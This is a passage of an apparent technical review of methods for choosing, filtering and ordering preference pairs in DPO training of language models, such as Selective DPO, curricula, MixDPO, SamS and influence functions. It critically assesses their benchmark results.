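In one of the three pairs with the highest held-out loss, the task is to say whether a sentence follows from a short text about World Cup tickets. The rejected response is "Yes." and the chosen one is a gushing paragraph in the childish style that the model learns to avoid from the easy pairs. Gao and colleagues think some of these three pairs are mislabelled. A model trained on the rest of the dataset would confidently predict the opposite label, however capable it was.

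So "beyond the model's capacity" may describe the pairs just past the cut-off better than the hardest ones. This is still a reason to leave out both kinds. But a developer who believed the capacity explanation would expect a larger model to be able to use the hardest pairs, and even a larger model can't learn anything useful from those that are mislabeled.

### Larger models and harder pairs

To test the capacity explanation, Gao and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes on Argilla-7k, with ten runs per size. They sorted the pairs from easy to hard, measured the win rate at different shares of the data, and fitted a parabola to the results. The peak of the parabola is the best share to use.

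| Model size | Best share of the data, easiest first |
|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 63.7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 71.2% |
| 14 billion parameters | 81.3% |

The pattern fits the capacity explanation. The best share rises by 6 to 10 percentage points for each doubling in model size. If that continued, there would be no reason to leave out any pairs when training a model of somewhere between 50 and 120 billion parameters. Three data points from one model family on one dataset can't support that extrapolation, but they suggest that a cut-off found on a small model will discard useful pairs when applied to a larger one. A parabola also has a peak by construction, and the true curve might be nearly flat around it.

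The ranking transfers between model sizes better than the cut-off does. Pairs that were easy for a small model were usually easy for a larger one, and pairs that were hard for a large model were usually hard for a smaller one. A 7-billion-parameter model trained using a ranking from 3-billion-parameter models benefited, though somewhat less than from its own ranking. Reusing a smaller model's ranking could save a good deal of computing time, because the whole procedure takes about 3.5 times the training of ordinary DPO. Training six models on half the data each is equivalent to three full runs, and the final run on the easier half adds another half.

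### Selective DPO on benchmarks

The full method, Selective DPO, keeps the easier half of UltraFeedback and trains on it from easy to hard. Gao and colleagues report that on AlpacaEval 2, its raw win rate against GPT-4-Turbo's responses is 9–16 percentage points higher than ordinary DPO's, without correcting for length. The table also includes SimPO and WPO, two variants of DPO that keep all the pairs and change the loss.

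| Model | Training | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | DPO | 12.5 | 15.1 | 10.4 |
| Mistral 7B | SimPO | 20.8 | 21.5 | 16.6 |
| Mistral 7B | WPO | 23.7 | 24.4 | 16.7 |
| Mistral 7B | Selective DPO | 28.9 | 27.1 | 17.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | DPO | 15.5 | 18.2 | 15.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | SimPO | 20.3 | 22.0 | 23.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | WPO | 22.2 | 23.1 | 23.1 |
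| Llama 3 8B | Selective DPO | 25.3 | 24.9 | 24.1 |

Correcting for response length cuts Selective DPO's gain over DPO by about 30%, from 16.4 to 12.0 points for Mistral and from 9.8 to 6.7 for Llama. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that Selective DPO tends to favour longer responses. They took the DPO scores from the SimPO paper instead of training the DPO models themselves, so part of the gain could come from differences between the two teams' set-ups.

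A bigger worry is that Gao and colleagues chose the 50% cut-off for UltraFeedback from experiments on the same 805 AlpacaEval 2 prompts they used for the final results. They also suggest that developers tune the cut-off on AlpacaEval 2. In the earlier experiments, including the one on model size, the judge was ArmoRM, an explicit reward model, so a policy could score higher by exploiting ArmoRM's biases without giving better responses. The final results used GPT-4-Turbo as the judge instead. This guards against ArmoRM's particular biases, but not against a cut-off that happens to suit these prompts, or against biases that both judges share, such as favouring longer responses.

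Arena-Hard is a better test because the team didn't use it to choose the cut-off, though GPT-4-Turbo is the judge there too. Selective DPO still beats ordinary DPO by 6.6 points with Mistral and 8.2 with Llama, so the benefit over DPO seems real. But its lead over WPO shrinks from 5.2 raw points to 0.3 with Mistral and from 3.1 to 1.0 with Llama. On this evidence, leaving out half the pairs works about as well as keeping them all and changing the loss.

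Leaving out hard pairs can also weaken a skill. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, Mistral scored 40.7% before preference training, 30.4% after ordinary DPO, and 14.5% after Selective DPO. Gao and colleagues say the score fell because the method often discards mathematical pairs as too hard, and because the model often gave the right answer in a chatty style that the benchmark doesn't accept. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%. The other three models scored between one and six points lower with Selective DPO than with ordinary DPO.

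Qi and colleagues, who kept the pairs with the smallest gaps, also lost accuracy on reasoning. The two methods select from opposite ends of the difficulty scale, but both can leave too few pairs about mathematics. A developer using either method could check the mix of subjects in the remaining pairs.

### Wide reward gaps and an oracle

Selective DPO applies only to DPO, and Gao and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to training with an explicit reward model. They also find that ArmoRM's reward gaps overlap heavily between pairs with low and high held-out loss, so we can infer little about one measure of difficulty from evidence about the other. The case for leaving out pairs with small reward gaps therefore needs evidence from different experiments.

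The argument for leaving out the hardest pairs usually begins with label noise. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a judge picks the worse of two responses 27% of the time when their true scores differ by 1, but only 5% of the time when they differ by 3. Closely matched pairs therefore get most of the wrong labels.

*Less is More* (2025) argues that this kind of noise shrinks the parameters that DPO learns. For example, if the true gap is 3, the better response should win 95% of comparisons. Randomly flipping a fifth of the labels lowers that to 77%, and the gap that best fits the labels falls to 1.2. The paper therefore selects pairs with large gaps. Because any single reward model is also noisy, the paper combines the gap from an external reward model with the implicit reward gap into a single probability that the preference is right.

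In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) study explicit reward models. They calculate the mean squared error between the loss on a sample of pairs and the loss expected over all possible pairs, and find that it is smaller when the preference gaps are larger and more consistent. They filtered preference data to favor such pairs and used it to train reward models from three open models. The filtered data produced more accurate reward models and better policies, and they report that the conclusion also holds for DPO.

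Neither argument fully rebuts the curvature argument for near-ties, which already allows for judges who sometimes choose the worse response. Noise that follows the Bradley-Terry model therefore doesn't by itself make near-ties useless. They could still be a poor choice if labellers make mistakes that the model doesn't allow for, or if the two responses are so alike that the update is weak, as Xie and colleagues found.

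Removing the noise is one way to separate these explanations. In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues assume access to an oracle, a reward model whose scores they treat as the truth. In ordinary data, a pair can have a small score gap because the responses are equally good or because the model that scored them is mistaken. With an oracle, only the first is possible, and if the oracle also decides which response is chosen, no pair is mislabeled.

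One study compared easy and hard pairs in three kinds of training: explicit reward models, DPO, and GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several responses to a prompt and shifts the model towards those that score above the group's average. Easier pairs consistently gave better results, especially with smaller base models, and they kept their advantage when the reward estimates were noisy. Training on the easiest 20% often matched or beat training on the full dataset, with a fifth of the post-training compute.

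This is the most direct evidence against choosing small gaps, because the gaps come from the same source in all three kinds of training. It also matches Gao and colleagues' finding that small models gain most from easy pairs, although the two teams measure difficulty differently. The machine learning conference ICLR lists the paper for 2026 without naming a track. It was probably a workshop paper, which usually gets a lighter review than a main-programme paper.

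The 20% figure is less impressive given that even a random tenth of the data often beat the full dataset in Qi and colleagues' DPO experiments. The fivefold saving also leaves out the work of scoring the pairs, which a developer without an oracle would have to do. Selecting for wide gaps tends to raise the quality of the chosen responses and lower that of the rejected ones, so a DPO model might improve because it trains on better answers rather than because the pairs are easier to rank.

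*Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) found that training on the hardest 10% of examples gave the best performance on reasoning tasks. This seems to contradict the result for GRPO, but the paper ranks individual problems by how often the base model solves them, not pairs by their reward gap. In GRPO, a model learns nothing from a problem when its sampled answers are all right or all wrong, because every answer then gets the average reward. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the variance of its results is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 whether it solves the problem nine times in ten or once in ten. As the model improves, the variance falls towards zero for the easier problem and rises towards its maximum of 0.25 for the harder one. Hard problems therefore provide a training signal for longer, an advantage with no direct counterpart in a fixed set of preference pairs.

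### Sampling with the reference model

Held-out loss requires extra training, and a reward gap requires a reward model. Diwan, Ergen and colleagues (2025), in *Clear Preferences Leave Traces*, propose a filter for DPO that needs neither. It uses only the reference model, which DPO has to run on every response anyway. The filter keeps a pair if

| log π_ref(chosen) / length of chosen − log π_ref(rejected) / length of rejected | ≥ δ

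where π_ref is the probability under the reference model, each length is in tokens, and δ is a threshold. Dividing by length stops long responses from looking improbable merely because they contain more tokens. If the chosen response averages −0.8 per token and the rejected one −2.0, the difference is 1.2, and the pair passes a threshold of 1. It would also pass if the two numbers were swapped, because the filter ignores the sign.

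The filter therefore doesn't depend on whether the reference model ranks the pair correctly. Diwan and colleagues argue that a large difference in probability indicates a clear difference in quality, even when the model favours the worse response. They checked this on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 had rated every response, and found that the average difference between the two responses' ratings grew as they raised the threshold. By this measure, a pair that the reference model badly misranks counts as clear, whereas Qi and colleagues would put a pair with a strongly negative implicit gap among the hardest.

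They then trained three models on UltraFeedback with different thresholds and tested them on MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades responses from 1 to 10.

| Model | All pairs | Best filtered score | Share of pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 6.96 | 7.13 | 70% |
| First Llama 8B model | 7.40 | 7.80 | 31% |
| Second Llama 8B model | 7.74 | 7.88 | 57% |

The two Llama models are versions 3 and 3.1, but the paper's text and table label them differently. Models trained on the filtered data scored at least as well as those trained on the full dataset, and Mistral did so with as little as 21% of the pairs. That is useful even if the scores don't improve, because the filter takes almost no compute.

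It is less certain whether they do improve. Diwan and colleagues chose each model's best threshold using the same benchmark they report, and the best threshold differed between models. With the stricter thresholds, Mistral gained only 0.01 and 0.03, which could easily be chance. They didn't train on random subsets of the same size, so the experiment can't show how much of the result comes from the filter. GPT-4 also both rated the training data and graded the trained models.

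They report gains of 0.4 points or more in coding, mathematics and reasoning, and 0.2 to 0.4 elsewhere. These figures look too large for the overall scores. MT-Bench has eight categories, so gains of 0.4 in those three and 0.2 in the other five would raise the average by about 0.28, but Mistral's rose by only 0.17.

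## The case for ordering pairs from easy to hard

When Gao and colleagues discarded half the pairs as too hard, one of their models lost much of its ability in mathematics. A curriculum is meant to avoid that loss by saving the hard pairs for later. The argument is that difficulty depends on the model's current state, so a pair that isn't useful at the start of training may become useful once the model has learned the easier ones.

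Huang, Ban and colleagues (2025) give some support for the premise in *Adaptive Batch-Wise Sample Scheduling for Direct Preference Optimization*. They tracked the DPO loss on 16 pairs over 30,000 training steps and found that the pairs' relative difficulty changed. But 16 pairs is a small sample, and a change in difficulty doesn't prove that saving hard pairs for later helps.

### From ranked responses to stages

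Pattnaik and colleagues brought the idea to language models in 2024 with Curri-DPO, which Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) describe in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*. Each prompt has four responses, which a judge ranks from best to worst. The best response is the chosen one in every pair. The model trains first on pairs where the rejected response is the worst of the four, then on pairs where it is the third best, and finally on pairs where it is the second best. *STAGE* (2026) adapts the scheme by using model size in place of a judge. Its rejected responses come from a 0.6-billion-parameter model in the first stage, then from models of 8 and 30 billion parameters.

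Curri-DPO compares the difficulty of pairs only within the same prompt, so an "easy" pair for a hard prompt can be harder than a "hard" pair for a simple one. Within each stage, the pairs come in random order.

It also replaces the reference model at the end of each stage with the model trained so far, which changes more than the order of the pairs. At the start of each new stage, the trained model and the reference are identical, so every implicit reward is zero. Every pair then has a gap of zero and a gradient weight of 0.5, however well the model already ranks it. DPO also stops penalising the distance the model has already moved from its starting point. When Kumar and colleagues tested their own staged method, the difference in log-probability between chosen and rejected test responses jumped each time the reference changed.

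Croitoru, Hondru and colleagues (2024) applied a curriculum to image generators in *Curriculum Direct Preference Optimization for Diffusion and Consistency Models*. A reward model ranks the images for a prompt, and pairs further apart in rank count as easier. With ten images and three levels, the easy pairs would be 7 to 9 places apart, the medium ones 4 to 6, and the hard ones 1 to 3. Training starts with the easy pairs, then adds the medium and hard ones in turn while keeping the earlier pairs. If the three phases were equally long, the model would see each easy pair about ten times as often as each hard one. Croitoru and colleagues report that their method matched ordinary DPO for image models with a tenth as many images.

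Kumar and colleagues combine Curri-DPO's stages with an older method from machine translation, competence-based sampling, which draws each batch from a growing pool of pairs. After t of T training steps, the pool contains the easiest fraction

c(t) = √[(1 − c₀²) · t/T + c₀²]

of the data, where c₀ is the fraction at the start. With c₀ = 0.1, the pool holds about half the pairs after a quarter of training and 87% after three quarters.

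The method has the untrained model answer each prompt and classes the pair as hard if that answer is closer in meaning to the unsafe response than to the safe one. Across three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, it lowered the rate of harmful responses on unfamiliar prompts by an average of 13.6 percentage points, presumably relative to ordinary DPO.

They cleaned the data first, which may matter as much as the curriculum for repeating the result. Using GPT-4o-mini as a judge, they found that 82% of the chosen responses in PKU-SafeRLHF were unsafe and 87% of the rejected responses in HH-RLHF were safe. They kept only pairs with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one. The hard pairs used late in training were therefore much less likely to be mislabelled than hard pairs in the original datasets.

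### Imitating the better response in near-ties

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right*, also train on the hard pairs last, but with a different loss. Their method, MixDPO, measures difficulty without extra computation, using the gap between the ratings a language model gave the two responses when the dataset was built. It runs DPO on the pairs with a gap of at least 0.5, widest first. On the remaining 7,387 pairs of UltraFeedback, about 12% of the dataset, it switches to supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the chosen response and ignores the rejected one.

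The reason for the switch is that DPO tends to lower the probability of both responses, an effect Pang and colleagues think is stronger when the two are similar. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the chosen response directly. It should also suffer less from labelling errors. If the two responses are about equally good, a wrong label only makes the model imitate one decent response instead of another, whereas DPO would train it to avoid a response about as good as the chosen one.

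Many of these pairs may be exact ties, since the paper describes 0.5 as the smallest margin between scores. Pang and colleagues also ran DPO on 2,000 tied pairs in which both responses were good and, separately, on 2,000 in which both were bad. Llama's raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 10.2% to 6.3% with the good pairs and to 7.6% with the bad ones, but Mistral's rose slightly, so DPO on ties isn't always harmful.

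The main results compare MixDPO with ordinary DPO and with Selective DPO, the method of Gao and colleagues that discards the harder half.

| Model | Training | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Starting model | 10.2 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 47.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | DPO | 16.8 | 9.4 | 20.4 | 52.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | Selective DPO | 30.4 | 8.9 | 20.5 | 52.5 |
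| Llama 3 8B | MixDPO | 36.7 | 14.4 | 16.6 | 54.0 |
| Mistral 7B | Starting model | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 38.5 |
| Mistral 7B | DPO | 4.7 | 5.1 | 10.0 | 30.5 |
| Mistral 7B | Selective DPO | 5.5 | 3.9 | 10.2 | 28.5 |
| Mistral 7B | MixDPO | 6.7 | 7.7 | 10.2 | 38.5 |

MixDPO beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 with both models. On Arena-Hard, it scored nearly four points below DPO with Llama and matched DPO with Mistral, so the claim that it "consistently" improves on DPO is too strong. The GSM8K scores better support keeping hard pairs, because Mistral lost eight points of math accuracy with DPO and ten with Selective DPO, but none with MixDPO.

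The comparison with Selective DPO is doubtful. In another experiment, Pang and colleagues started from the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 and measured a raw win rate of 1.1% for Selective DPO and 20.3% for ordinary DPO. Huang and colleagues started from the same model and measured 40.9% for Selective DPO and 37.9% for ordinary DPO. They used a different judge model, but this is unlikely to explain why Selective DPO did slightly better than ordinary DPO in their study and far worse in the other, so something probably went wrong in Pang and colleagues' run.

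To find out what the supervised stage contributes, Pang and colleagues ran the same sorted DPO stage and then did one of three things with the hard pairs: continue with DPO, discard them, or fine-tune on the chosen responses. Fine-tuning gave the best length-corrected win rate, at little cost to the raw one. The benefit depends heavily on which pairs get this treatment, however, as these results for Llama show:

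| Training | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected |
|---|---|---|
| MixDPO, threshold 0.5 | 36.7 | 14.4 |
| MixDPO, threshold 1 | 25.5 | 6.5 |
| MixDPO, threshold 1.5 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| MixDPO, hardest tenth swapped with the next tenth | 30.3 | 8.7 |
| Ordinary DPO | 16.8 | 9.4 |

Raising the threshold to 1.5 moves about half the dataset to supervised fine-tuning, and the raw win rate falls below that of the starting model. This suggests that UltraFeedback's chosen responses aren't good enough to imitate in bulk. Pang and colleagues present the swap in the fourth row as a test of robustness to noisy ratings. The result is still comparable with other methods, but the swap removes the entire length-corrected gain over DPO. A developer whose ratings are noisy, or who can't tune the threshold, shouldn't expect the headline result.

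They also tried measuring difficulty by the gap between a reward model's scores for the two responses and by the distance between the responses' embeddings. Both did worse than the ratings, but those runs used a learning rate ten times lower, so the comparison doesn't show which measure is best.

### Separating hard prompts from hard pairs

A pair can be hard because the two responses are nearly equal or because the prompt is difficult. In *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) measure the two separately. For the pair, they take the absolute difference between GPT-4's scores for the responses. For the prompt, they sample ten responses from the starting model and use a second language model to compute each one's perplexity, or how improbable the text is. They count the prompt as difficult if the perplexities vary widely. This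 measure is indirect, but it correlated at 0.68 with people's ratings of 500 prompts. The two kinds of difficulty were almost unrelated in the datasets, with correlations of about 0.1.

Li and colleagues justify the split by breaking the variance of the DPO gradient into two parts, one from the gradient weight and one from the direction of the update. They attribute the first to near-ties, arguing that a gap close to zero makes the weight swing between 0 and 1. This seems mistaken, because pairs whose gaps stay near zero all have weights close to 0.5. Their measurements are also hard to interpret, because gradient variance was up to twice as high for pairs with "high" distinguishability, which the paper defines as the clear ones. Either the paper uses the label differently here or the result contradicts the theory. The case for the method therefore rests on the experiments.

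One method sorts prompts by difficulty and response pairs by closeness, with three levels of each, and trains on one cell of the resulting nine-cell grid at a time. A fixed path through the grid can finish the easy prompts before moving to harder ones, or finish the clear pairs before moving to closer ones. It can also move diagonally, raising both kinds of difficulty together. One diagonal path starts with easy prompts and clear pairs, moves to medium prompts with clear pairs, then to easy prompts with medium pairs, and ends with the hardest prompts and closest pairs. Each stage mixes in some pairs from the previous cell, and the method replaces the reference model whenever the trained model has drifted too far from it.

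The adaptive version chooses the path during training. After each stage, it computes the DPO loss on held-out pairs from every cell the model has not yet trained on, then moves to the cell where the loss has fallen the most.

Li and colleagues trained a Llama 3 8B model on UltraFeedback and a Qwen 2.5 7B model on OpenAssistant, a dataset of human rankings. One of their baselines keeps the stages and the reference updates but assigns pairs to stages at random.

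| Training | UltraFeedback, MT-Bench | UltraFeedback, Arena-Hard | OpenAssistant, MT-Bench | OpenAssistant, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 8.15 | 35.2 | 7.68 | 30.5 |
| Random stages | 8.08 | 34.5 | 7.60 | 29.5 |
| Ordered by prompt difficulty | 8.12 | 35.9 | 7.65 | 30.8 |
| Ordered by pair difficulty | 8.28 | 38.5 | 7.82 | 33.2 |
| Best fixed path on the grid | 8.48 | 41.2 | 8.02 | 36.2 |
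| Adaptive path | 8.52 | 41.8 | 8.05 | 36.5 |

Training with random stages did slightly worse than ordinary DPO, so the stages and reference updates alone can't explain the gains. Compared with random stages, ordering by pair difficulty added about four points on Arena-Hard, and the best diagonal path added nearly seven. Arena-Hard scores varied by about one point between training runs, so these differences are unlikely to be chance. Ordering by prompt difficulty alone barely helped, so it is surprising that it adds so much when combined with pair difficulty.

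The gains were largest on the hardest cell of the test set, and mathematics improved most among the MT-Bench categories. Both patterns would be expected if delaying hard pairs helped the model learn from them. The result also held when ArmoRM scored the pairs instead of GPT-4, and when people compared the responses. Measuring prompt difficulty takes about 18 GPU-hours for UltraFeedback.

### Choosing half of every batch

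Huang and colleagues choose pairs during DPO training rather than ordering them in advance. Their method, SamS, trains a small second network, the scheduler, to choose pairs from each batch. They treat this as a contextual bandit problem, in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses among options using a description of each one and learns from the rewards of those it chose.

SamS describes each pair using the language model's internal activations. It averages these over the tokens of the text, and a small encoder combines the averages from all the layers into one vector. Because the activations change as the model learns, the same pair has a different description later in training. From a batch of 64 pairs, the scheduler selects the 32 with the highest predicted reward, and only those are used to update the language model.

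The reward has a batch part and a pair part. The batch part compares the loss before and after the update. If A is the sum of e^loss over the current batch before the update, and B is the same sum over the next batch after it, the batch part is

(A − B) / max(A, B)

For DPO, e^loss equals 1 + e^−Δ, where Δ is the implicit reward gap. A pair with a gap of −3 adds about 21 to the sum, while a pair with a gap of 3 adds about 1, so a few badly misranked pairs can decide the result. The two sums also cover different pairs, so the reward will sometimes be high just because the next batch is easier. All the selected pairs share this part of the reward, whether or not they contributed to the improvement.

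The pair part is higher when the implicit reward gap is wide and the model gives the chosen response a low probability. SamS therefore favours pairs that are easy to rank but whose better response the model is unlikely to write. The formula doesn't correct the log-probability for length, so it probably also favours long responses.

The scheduler has one network that predicts a pair's reward and another that predicts the first network's error. SamS adds the two predictions, with a weight on the second, so that it also tries pairs whose value the first network may have underestimated. Both networks update one step late, after DPO has computed the loss on the next batch, so the reward requires no extra pass through the language model.

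Training took 2.4 hours, compared with 2.3 for ordinary DPO, and used about 18% less memory. Updating the model on half as many pairs should save time, so the scheduler presumably offsets the saving. It isn't clear whether the 2.4 hours include pretraining the encoder, which happens before DPO starts.

Huang and colleagues also ran DPO on a random half of each batch. AlpacaEval 2 gave these win rates:

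| Model | Measure | All pairs | Random half | Half chosen by SamS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Raw | 24.9 | 23.8 | 36.2 |
| Mistral 7B | Length-corrected | 26.8 | 25.2 | 33.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | Raw | 37.9 | 36.2 | 40.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | Length-corrected | 40.3 | 37.5 | 42.2 |

SamS clearly selects better pairs than chance. The paper reports length-corrected gains of 5.5 to 8.4 points over training on a random half of the pairs across four set-ups, although the Llama figures above differ by only 4.7. With Mistral, the gain over training on all pairs falls from 11.3 to 6.8 points after correcting for length, which fits the suspicion that SamS favours long responses.

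These experiments used pairs made from the highest- and lowest-scoring of five responses, so there were few near-ties to avoid. SamS had a smaller advantage when a better reward model did the scoring. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that the method is most useful when the data are poor. After they flipped a fifth of the labels in HH-RLHF, accuracy on test pairs fell from about 64% to 58% with ordinary DPO and from 67% to 64% with DPO plus SamS.

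On the original HH-RLHF data, selecting 75% of each batch gave slightly better accuracy than selecting 50%, and selecting 25% did worse than using every pair. Removing the network that predicts errors lowered accuracy from 67% to 65%. The ablations don't include a simple rule that picks the pairs with the highest pair reward, without any scheduler. That comparison would show whether the learned scheduler is worth using.

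### What the order adds

The evidence on order seems to conflict. Gao and colleagues found that filtering matters more than order, but Li and colleagues kept all the pairs and found that order made a large difference. Pang and colleagues also report that DPO worked better on sorted pairs than on shuffled ones.

These results may be compatible because most curricula also reduce how much the model learns from hard pairs. In competence-based sampling, hard pairs enter the pool late and so have fewer chances to be drawn. If c₀ is close to zero, a pair harder than a fraction d of the others appears 2(1 − d) times as often as the average pair. The easiest pairs therefore appear twice as often as average, and the hardest tenth appear only a tenth as often as average. Kumar and colleagues use competence-based sampling within each of their three stages, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove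 it.

The learning rate can have the same effect even if the model sees every pair equally often. Li and colleagues raise the rate over the first 10% of training and then lower it along a cosine curve. If that curve runs once over all nine stages and ends at zero, the average rate during the last stage is only about 1% of the peak, and the model would learn almost nothing from the hardest cell. Pang and colleagues also use a cosine schedule, so in their sorted runs the closest pairs get the smallest updates. Random stages don't control for this, because the low rate falls on a random mixture of pairs. Training with a constant rate, or from hard to easy, would separate the benefit of seeing easy pairs first from the benefit of learning less from hard ones, but Li and colleagues tried neither.

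The experiments support training on pairs from easy to hard, but they don't show that a model needs easy pairs to prepare it for hard ones. MixDPO's GSM8K results are a better argument for keeping hard pairs rather than dropping them, and MixDPO uses a different loss for the hardest ones.

The gain from adapting the order during training looks small. On UltraFeedback, the adaptive path of Li and colleagues beat the best fixed path by 0.6 points on Arena-Hard, which is within the variation between runs. On OpenAssistant, it beat the best fixed path by 0.3 points. The adaptive path was also nearly the same as one of the fixed paths, with only about three of the 36 possible pairs of cells in a different order. In practice, adapting the order is useful because the developer doesn't have to choose a path, and the best diagonal path was different for each dataset.

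Huang and colleagues compare adaptive and fixed selection. With Llama, SamS and Selective DPO had almost the same win rates, but Selective DPO took about seven hours, mostly to measure how hard the pairs were, while SamS took 2.4 hours. When SamS chose three quarters of each batch from the pairs that Selective DPO had kept, the length-corrected win rate rose from 41.7% to 46.5%. That is a larger gain than either method achieved alone, but without a random three quarters for comparison, it's uncertain how much of it came from SamS's choices.

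## The case for scoring each pair by its effect on held-out performance

A pair can be hard because it teaches something the model has not yet learned or because its label is wrong, and its reward gap may be the same in both cases. Difficulty is therefore only a proxy for whether training on the pair makes the model better at judging pairs it has not seen.

### From retraining to a dot product

Leave-one-out retraining measures a pair's effect directly. The developer trains one model on all the data and another on everything except that pair, then compares their losses on a validation set of pairs kept out of training. If the loss is higher without the pair, the pair was helpful. Scoring 50,000 pairs this way would take 50,001 training runs.

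Influence functions estimate the same effect from a single trained model. They approximate how held-out performance would change if a pair's weight in the training loss changed very slightly, rather than if the pair were removed. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) traces the method to robust statistics in the 1970s.

The simplest version scores a pair by the effect of one training step on it. Let g be the gradient of the pair's loss and v the gradient of the average validation loss. A step of size η on the pair moves the parameters by −ηg, which changes the validation loss by about −η(v · g). The pair is helpful if the dot product v · g is positive, because the validation loss falls, and harmful if it is negative.

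Suppose a reward model scores a response as w₁ × accuracy + w₂ × length. Both parameters start at zero, so the model gives each response in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred, and the validation loss is 0.693. In the only validation pair, the chosen response is 2 units more accurate and 1 unit shorter than the rejected one, which gives v = (−1, 0.5).

| Training pair | Chosen minus rejected (accuracy, length) | Gradient g | v · g | Validation loss after a step of 0.1 |
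|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | (1, 0) | (−0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.644 |
| Harmful | (0, 2) | (0, −1) | −0.5 | 0.744 |

Suppose two training pairs both have a reward gap of zero, so they are equally hard, but training on one lowers the validation loss and training on the other raises it. The harmful pair may still be labelled correctly. For example, the labeller may have sensibly preferred the longer of two equally accurate answers, and the pair raises the loss only because the preferred answers in the validation set tend to be shorter.

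The full influence function is v · H⁻¹g, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. It accounts for how strongly the rest of the data constrain each parameter. If the loss curved four times as sharply along the length parameter as along the accuracy parameter, one pair could shift the length parameter only a quarter as far, and the harmful pair's score would shrink from −0.5 to −0.125. With a billion parameters, H has 10¹⁸ entries, so researchers either approximate it or omit it, which leaves the dot product v · g.

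In DPO, a pair's gradient weight affects how much training on it changes held-out performance, and the gradient's direction determines whether that change is an improvement. A pair the model has already learned therefore scores close to zero, while a badly misranked pair can be very helpful or very harmful.

### Training on the middle third

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, tested whether pairs with high influence are the best to train on. They drew 5,000 training pairs, 3,000 validation pairs and 300 test pairs from UltraFeedback, and trained two small language models on the training pairs with DPO for five epochs. After each epoch, they computed the dot product of each training pair's gradient with the validation gradient, split the pairs into thirds by this score, and continued training from that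 checkpoint on each third separately.

| Third, by influence | Loss on test pairs | Average implicit reward gap on test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Rises | Falls below zero |
| Middle | Falls steadily | Rises |
| Highest | Falls, then rises | Keeps rising |

The lowest third did badly, as expected, but the middle third did better than the highest. With the highest third, the average gap and the loss eventually rose together. A wider gap means a lower loss for any single pair, but both averages can rise when a few gaps become very wide while many others shrink. Suppose ten test pairs all have a gap of 1, so the average loss is 0.31. If three of the gaps grow to 9 and the other seven fall to −1, the average gap rises to 2 and the average loss to 0.92.

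Zhang and colleagues therefore propose the truncated influence function, which keeps only pairs whose influence lies between two thresholds. They think the highest-influence third fails because the model overfits to an imperfect validation set. Preferences are subjective, so the validation gradient points only roughly towards what people want, and the pairs that align with it most may also align with its errors.

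This explanation has two problems. First, Zhang and colleagues support it with a calculation showing that noise in the validation labels weakens the correlation between measured and true influence, but the correlation is still positive. The highest third should therefore normally still be the most helpful on average, just by a smaller amount. Second, the test pairs come from the same dataset as the validation pairs, so they would probably share any systematic bias in the validation set, and learning that bias would lower the test loss.

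Another possible explanation is that the scores go out of date, because the dot product predicts the effect of only one small step. The highest-scoring pairs tend to have large gradients that point in similar directions, so a model trained only on them may keep moving the same way after it has stopped helping. Training on the middle third probably changes the model more gently, because it includes many pairs that the model has already learned, as Zhang and colleagues point out. Scoring the pairs again every few steps would show which explanation is right.

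### Replacing gradients with two forward passes

Computing the dot products for those 5,000 pairs took more than three hours for the model with 0.6 billion parameters and ten hours for the one with about a billion. Zhang and colleagues propose two substitutes that don't need gradients.

LossDiff is the pair's loss under the current model minus its loss under an auxiliary model trained on the validation set. If the auxiliary model is one gradient step away from the current one, its parameters differ by −ηv, so LossDiff is approximately η(v · g). In practice the auxiliary model trains on thousands of pairs and moves much further than one step, but the correlation between LossDiff and influence was still 0.77 for the smaller model.

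The implicit reward gap under the current model is even simpler, since it doesn't use the validation set. Its correlation with influence was 0.67 for the larger model, so pairs with strongly negative gaps tended to be the most harmful. This suggests that Qi and colleagues' method, which selects such pairs first, may favour harmful ones, although it computes the gap with different models. The correlation weakened during training and was only 0.06 for the larger model after five epochs. By then, the model may have memorised most of the labels.

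The combined method, LossDiff-IRM, keeps a pair only if both scores are in their middle ranges. LossDiff becomes inaccurate when the auxiliary model moves too far for the one-step approximation, while the implicit gap doesn't reflect disagreement between the current model and the validation set. Because the two scores go wrong for different reasons, one may still exclude a harmful pair that the other wrongly puts in its middle range.

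After one epoch, the pairs selected by LossDiff-IRM had an overlap of 0.78 and 0.77 with those selected by exact influence for the two models, compared with 0.67 to 0.70 for either score alone. Overlap is the number of pairs in both selections divided by the size of the smaller selection. Two random selections that each keep 60% of a dataset would have an overlap of about 0.6, so these figures are only modest support for the substitute. Stronger support is that a language model with 410 million parameters performed about equally well whether Zhang and colleagues chose its training pairs with LossDiff-IRM or with exact influence.

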